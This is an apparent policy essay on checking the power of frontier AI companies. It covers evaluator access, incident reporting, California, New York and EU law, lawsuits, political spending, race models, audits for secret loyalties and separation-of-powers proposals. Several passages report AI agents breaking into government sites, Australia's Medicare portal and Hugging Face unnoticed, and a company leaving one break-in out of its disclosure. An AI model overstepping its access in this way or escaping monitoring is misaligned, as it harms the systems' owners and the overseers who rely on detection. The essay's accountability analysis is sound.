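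Apollo had insisted on being free to describe the conditions and limits of its work in public, and OpenAI agreed, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. By 4 December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits may leave Apollo unable to establish whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. Without the right to speak about its access, Apollo might have published a vague finding that readers mistook for evidence that the models were safe.

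None of these evaluators can stop a release, so somebody else has to act on what they find. The companies also invited them in and could decline to renew the arrangements. A company with something serious to hide would have the strongest reason to do so.

### How governments heard about the break-ins

Several of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, got into outside computer systems in 2026. Görgen's account of these incidents shows how much governments rely on companies and volunteers to tell them when something goes wrong.

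In the middle of the year, OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the SEC without OpenAI noticing. Researchers at Transluce, a small nonprofit, found the intrusions, and OpenAI confirmed them in September. The government relied on Transluce to learn of them, even though the Commerce Department houses the federal centre that tests AI models.

Another agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later, OpenAI published a list of incidents and its own protocol for reporting them, but left out the Medicare break-in. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the break-in public.

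OpenAI's defenders could fairly say that a company needs time to work out what an agent did, and that nobody has shown that OpenAI meant to deceive Australia. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed their own incidents, so voluntary reporting sometimes works. But outsiders can count only the incidents that a company admits or a researcher discovers, so they can't estimate how many more there were.

Some employees knew of the danger before any government did. Görgen cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had warned managers the company was not monitoring its new models adequately during tests. They gave this warning months before agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. A law that protects such employees when they talk to officials could help more than another reporting form.

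### What the statutes can compel

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does protect some of them. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report the most serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within a day if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This last duty is unusual and valuable because most other rules apply only once a company offers a model to customers.

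However, the law would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare break-in. Losing control of a model must be reported only if it kills or injures somebody. The law also covers catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developer in especially dangerous ways, but an agent that enters a health portal and hurts nobody seems to fit none of these categories.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in roughly every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

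New York's RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident, but it takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the highest fine is now $3 million.

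The European Union's AI Act is much stronger. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's current revenue, the maximum would be about $2 billion.

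Even that may not deter a determined company by itself. Suppose that breaking a rule lets Anthropic release a model three months earlier, which could bring in about $1.7 billion. If the company cares only about money, a fine deters it when

chance of having to pay × size of the fine > gain from breaking the rule.

A $1 million fine fails this test even if the company is certain to pay it. A $2 billion fine passes only if the company thinks it is at least 85% likely to pay in full, and regulators rarely impose the maximum. The power to pull a model from the European market is a stronger threat, because the company would lose the sales it broke the rule to get. But a company could choose to give up its European customers. The Act's main duties also begin when a developer puts a model on the market, so they cover a model used only inside the company poorly, if at all.

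Lawmakers have also delayed some of the EU's rules. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These systems include software that employers use to sort job applications, so applicants will wait longer for protection.

In the United States, the federal government threatens the state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. Congress could override state laws directly, and Anthropic's leaked draft bill proposed doing so for much of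 state AI law. A single federal standard might be simpler and stronger, or it might replace the few existing duties with very little.

### A lawsuit to stop development

Some campaigners have asked a court to block further development of the most advanced AI models, which no legislature has done. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

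If they won, the order would govern what happens inside the companies, which hardly any other outside check does. But there are serious obstacles. Since 2004, a private party suing under California's main unfair competition law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard to do for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Judges may also think that legislators should decide whether to halt an entire industry. Even a strong case could take years, while the companies release new models every few months.

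Lawsuits over specific incidents are more promising. A legal advocacy organisation has sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law over the attack on Hugging Face. The case involves an identifiable victim and a past event, and it could force OpenAI to hand over internal records even if the damages are small.

### Money in elections

Companies that dislike a law can also try to influence who writes the next one. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who later signed the White House accord for the company. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political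 funds. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

Researchers know little about what such spending achieves. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. They did find effects in primaries, where voters can't simply follow their party, and Leading the Future campaigned against Bores in a primary.

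The cryptocurrency industry is the closest recent comparison. In 2024 it spent about $40 million to defeat one of its critics, Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown lost, but he might well have lost anyway, since Trump carried Ohio by 11 points on the same day. The following year Congress passed a law the industry wanted, with votes from both parties. Some legislators may have changed their minds because of Brown's defeat, and others may have liked the bill.

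Spending of this kind can work without changing any election result, if legislators who see a colleague attacked decide not to sponsor a bill of their own. That effect would be almost impossible to measure. Money may not even be the industry's most effective tool, since Zuckerberg and Huang helped stall the planned federal standards body just by objecting to it.

Anthropic's donation poses a less obvious problem, though people who want stricter rules may welcome it. If AI companies fund both sides of the argument, the legislators who are supposed to check them will owe favours to one company or another.

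### Against an unwilling company

A check matters most when a company refuses to cooperate. The table sets out what each one could then do.

| Check | What happens if the company refuses |
|---|---|
| The 2023 promises and the 2026 accord | Bad publicity |
| The planned standards body | Expulsion at most, unless a law makes membership compulsory |
| Evaluators inside the company | They can report that they lost access |
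| California and New York law | Fines of $1 million to $3 million per violation |
| EU law | Fines of up to 3% of revenue, and removal of the model from the European market |
| A court order | Penalties for contempt, if the plaintiffs win |
| A US national security order | Loss of customers within days |

Only the last three could plausibly stop a company determined to go ahead. Of these, only a US national security order has taken a frontier model, Fable, away from its users. Anthropic's experience with the Department of War shows that officials may use such powers to punish a company as well as to protect the public. California's attorney general won concessions from OpenAI without any of these tools, but he had leverage only because the company was restructuring.

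The authorities with the most power over a company usually know the least about what happens inside it. The European Commission can remove a model from sale but has nobody working in Anthropic's offices. METR does have people there, and they saw evidence about the pace of Anthropic's research that the company would not let them publish, but they can't order anyone to do anything. If the law let evaluators show a regulator whatever they had to redact for the public, and let the regulator act on it, a company could no longer keep such evidence from the authorities with power over it. Neither the accord nor the companies' plan for a standards body includes such a right.

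## Can power over AI be divided without adding other dangers?

Letting evaluators take their evidence to a regulator would spread power over AI without creating any new AI companies. Having many independent developers would spread it further, but each extra competitor gives the others another reason to hurry and is another place from which criminals could buy or steal a dangerous model. A single developer would have no competitors to race, but it would have more power than any company has today.

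More developers also mean more chances for someone to make a bad decision. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides for everyone. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release, the chance that at least one releases it is 19% with two developers and 41% with five.

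80,000 Hours grants that having only one developer would reduce racing and catastrophic misuse, but adds that the struggle to become that developer could make everyone more reckless.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *µ*, with all values equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

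A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that *n* teams have all chosen the same safety level and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

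(*ε*/*µ*) × *s* × *e* = *ε*/*n*, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. If *µ* and *e* are both 1, it is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Extra rivals make the race more dangerous because each team gains as much from a shortcut as before but is less likely to be the winner whose shortcut causes the disaster.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and his co-authors to three states of knowledge, with *µ* = 1 throughout.

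| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know where they stand, which surprised the three researchers. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead.

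The risk also depends on how much skill matters. If *µ* were 2, so that skill counted for more than shortcuts, two uninformed teams with an enmity of 1 would take full precautions, while five would have a 60% chance of disaster. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can even reduce the risk, because only weak teams skimp on precautions and a weak team seldom beats four others.

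Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. Anyone worried about concentrated power would see a merger as a drawback, but the researchers' model leaves that drawback out. A single team would have no rivals to beat and would take full precautions, so it would get a perfect score in the model even if its owner went on to rule everyone else.

The percentages depend on the assumptions that the winner takes everything, every precaution slows development, and each team chooses its safety level only once, so they are not forecasts. Real companies, however, keep selling models after they lose first place. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that legal liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can weaken the pressure to cut corners.

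### When rivals can see each other

Companies can also change speed in response to a rival. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, and whenever the best AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race or stay level with safety research.

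Suppose that racing at full speed would make both firms' profits grow by 20% a year, and that safety research advances half as fast as AI could. If the firms slow AI to the pace of safety research, they give up 10 percentage points of growth a year. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, both firms do better by slowing down when racing carries a yearly disaster rate above 10%.

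Each firm may still be tempted to break away. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when the risk is low and can restrain each other when it is high enough. At levels in between, they find that either outcome is stable. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its latest models for a time, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

So openness about capabilities makes the race safer in this model but more dangerous in the 2013 one. This is because teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can use what they learn about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. Real developers can respond to each other, which favours the newer result and supports making companies disclose the models they use internally. But firms that care only about profits are a poor substitute for a public authority, since in the example they would earn more by racing even if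 the yearly disaster rate were 9%.

There is also a little experimental evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, which paid more but carried a growing risk of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option, contrary to the researchers' preregistered hypothesis.

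An exploratory analysis found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their opponent had done so, with about 1.8 times the odds in the fullest model. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but that result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show whether five would have behaved worse.

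People inside the companies describe similar pressure. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus that no company could risk slowing down alone. But OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), so one company can slow down, at least briefly.

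In the 2013 model, lowering enmity, or how much each team dreads a rival's victory, also makes racing safer without reducing the number of teams. Halving enmity cuts the risk for five uninformed teams from 80% to 60%, and for two teams from 50% to zero. Enmity presumably depends on what the winner could do to everybody else. If outsiders could block or punish the winner's decisions, the losers would have less to fear and less reason to gamble, so checks on power might also reduce racing.

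### Cotra's two remedies

Cotra proposes two ways to limit a leading company's power without creating more developers. One is her rule that AI companies must sell any model they use internally, which would stop them from keeping their best models to themselves. Outsiders could also test whatever a company was using.

A strict rule against companies using models they don't sell to the public would conflict with efforts to prevent misuse. In April 2026 it would have forced Anthropic either to sell Mythos to the public or to stop using it, while many of the flaws Mythos had found were still unrepaired. Davidson and colleagues would instead give dangerous capabilities to several trusted parties, starting with the people who defend critical systems. A law could combine the two ideas by letting a company delay public sale only if independent bodies got the model as soon as the company's own staff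 did. Somebody outside the company would have to choose those bodies, because the company would otherwise choose friendly ones.

The rule would also need to cover prices, since a company could otherwise comply while charging a million dollars a question. It would not narrow the gap in chips.

Cotra's other remedy is to make companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive to secretly train them otherwise. Today, people provide some protection because they can refuse illegal orders, and this would preserve part of it.

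AI that obeys the law would probably stop the worst abuses more reliably than the ordinary ones. A company that slanted its assistant's political answers might break no law. Davidson and colleagues note that planting a secret loyalty in a model may not be illegal either, so the rules would have to forbid it separately. They also worry that a leader could use a powerful AI adviser to search for a loophole that human officers would never take seriously but that a model following the letter of the law might accept.

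### Access, published rules and audits

Davidson and colleagues want legislators from all the major parties and independent auditors to have access to the most capable AI systems when those systems are too dangerous to release to the public. A legislature could then examine a president's case for emergency powers with tools as good as the president's. If courts had the same access, judges could test technical claims without relying entirely on one side's experts.

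All these bodies could still be misled at once if they used the same slanted model. Davidson and colleagues therefore want armed forces to develop their systems with AI from several independent providers. But a second developer adds far more of this protection than a fifth, because it is the first that can inspect a rival's work with comparable tools, so a few strong developers might provide most of the benefit without the worst of the racing.

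Another proposal is for companies to publish the rules they train their models to follow, often called a model specification. Users can then notice when an assistant breaks them. Davidson and colleagues also propose that companies show the full rules to several outside parties when a model does military work or AI research, and that they report how well their models comply.

A published rule doesn't prove that the company trained the model to follow it, so auditors also need to look for secret loyalties. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, auditors with access to a model's training data found an objective that researchers had planted, while a team that could only question the model did not. Davidson and colleagues would ideally also give auditors the training code and its change history.

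Companies can make it harder to plant a loyalty in a model by dividing up the work. Separate teams could write the rules, turn them into training data and train the model, and a second person could review every piece of code. An executive who wanted to tamper with the model would then have to win over several groups of people. This protection depends on human teams staying in charge of each stage after AI can do the work itself.

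Whistleblower protection also depends on having employees who can speak up. Some state laws already protect employees who report certain dangers, but a company run mostly by AI would have few of them. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI systems could themselves alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. That might work, though false alarms would be a serious problem, and users may not want an assistant that can report them.

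### A separation of powers for AI

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, try to fit measures like these into a constitutional design. They treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. Each actor can hold economic, physical or legally recognised authority, control information, and influence how people interpret it. Each can also restrain the others, as when people strike against a business or a business lobbies the state.

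One proposal, following Madison, would divide authority over AI between central and local bodies. Central institutions would include publicly owned computing capacity and an independent oversight body that could subpoena evidence. AI would be barred entirely from certain decisions, such as criminal sentencing. Local communities could refuse an AI system after studying its likely effects, and permission for AI to make certain decisions would expire unless renewed.

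Expiry dates could be a strong defence against entrenchment if they apply to a company's permission rather than to the checks on it. The company's supporters would then have to win a vote to keep the permission, which is usually harder than blocking the renewal of a check. The East India Company's charter kept running out, which gave Parliament regular chances to weaken the company.

Treating AI as a separate actor is less helpful when the problem is private power. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say they are describing how AI functions in society, not claiming that it is a person. But a reader of their scheme could still mistake a company's decision for the AI's and subpoena the wrong party.

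Public computing capacity would let universities, courts and auditors run models on computers that no AI company could switch off. It would be expensive, as Huawei's multibillion-dollar site at Horinger suggests. Using the computers to train a frontier model, rather than only to test existing models, would also add a competitor to the race.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn that organisations that try to divide authority over AI often end up with many committees that make few decisions. They want the central bodies to be small and powerful. Their design also assumes a liberal democracy with working courts, so it offers little to people who don't live in one.

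### Who could use each safeguard, and who could remove it

An executive who wants to escape a safeguard will look for a way to avoid triggering it, remove it or simply refuse to cooperate.

| Proposal | Who can trigger it? | Who can remove it? | Does it work if the company is unwilling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell any model used internally | A regulator, if the law allows | The legislature | Only if inspectors can see what the company runs |
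| Train models to obey the law | The model, by refusing an order | The company, by retraining it | No, unless outsiders can check the training |
| Give legislatures, courts and auditors access | Those bodies | The company, unless a law requires access | Only with a legal duty and a test that the company supplied its best model |
| Publish rules for model behaviour | Anyone who notices a breach | The company, unless a law requires publication | Partly, since outsiders can test only the models they can use |
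| Audit for secret loyalty | The company, or an auditor with a legal right | The company, if audits are voluntary | Only if the auditor can demand the training data |
| Protect whistleblowers | Any covered employee | The legislature | Yes, while enough people work there |
| Build public computing capacity | The public body that runs it | The legislature, by cutting its budget | Yes, for open-weight models |
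| Create an oversight body with subpoena power | The body itself | The legislature, or whoever can dismiss its members | Yes, if courts enforce its demands |

Most of these proposals would do little against an unwilling company unless a law backed them. Karpf (2026) makes this point in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responding to Amodei's comparison of METR's staff with bank examiners. Banks take their examiners seriously, he notes, because the government can impose severe penalties.

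The proposals also depend on one another. An auditor can't look for a secret loyalty in a model that nobody outside the company knows about, but a whistleblower could reveal the model, and an oversight body could then subpoena it. Subpoena power and whistleblower protection therefore seem the best places to start. Neither requires a regulator to match the company's technical skill from the outset or puts a dangerous model into more hands.

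Davidson and colleagues expect these safeguards to help, even though somebody powerful enough could still remove any of them, because many people who might seize power would do so only if an easy opportunity arose. A chief executive who had to dismiss the auditors, rewrite the access controls and explain both to a board might never try. Safeguards that barely slow down ordinary work would also be harder to remove on the pretext of efficiency.

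### How the remedies could backfire

Several of these laws would strengthen the state, and 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of companies could make it easier for officials to seize power themselves. A president who controlled the oversight body could use its subpoenas to harass a company that refused an order.

Supporters of oversight can reply that the new powers need not all go to the president. Legislators from several parties could appoint the body's members for fixed terms, and courts could review its demands. Davidson and colleagues also favour contracts that let either the government or the company veto an especially dangerous project. These arrangements would slow decisions, and they would offer little protection if one party controlled every branch of government. But, as with licensing, the danger would be smaller than with a national project, because officials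 would not command the AI themselves.

Talking about the danger may also make it worse. People who hear that a rival could use AI to take control may try to do so first, and a detailed description of the method could help them. In the 2013 model's terms, this publicity would increase enmity. 80,000 Hours suggests using less adversarial language and concentrating on work that is hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency, rather than detailed accounts of how somebody might seize power. That seems sensible, but silence would not keep the idea from those best placed to act on it, because Altman already discusses concentrated power in interviews and Amodei has published essays about it.

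Rules may also protect the largest companies from competition. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's safety proposals to a drug company designing approval rules so expensive that no generic medicine could reach the market. The big AI companies have asked for an exemption from antitrust law because they want to coordinate a slowdown, which the law might otherwise forbid. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call this request a ruse. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that companies might sometimes restrain one another without an agreement to slow down, if the danger is great enough and each can see what the others are building.

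Good historical evidence supports this worry. The US Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could fly between states, and in 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier (*Against AI regulatory capture*, The Alpena News, 2026). Congress opened the industry to competition in 1978 and later abolished the board.

But the board could keep newcomers out because they needed its permission to enter. None of the eight proposals in the table requires a new company to get permission before it builds a model. Audits could still be too expensive for a small company, so the law should exempt developers whose models are well behind the frontier. Cotra's rule on internal models would probably burden the leading companies most, because they have the most valuable models to keep to themselves.
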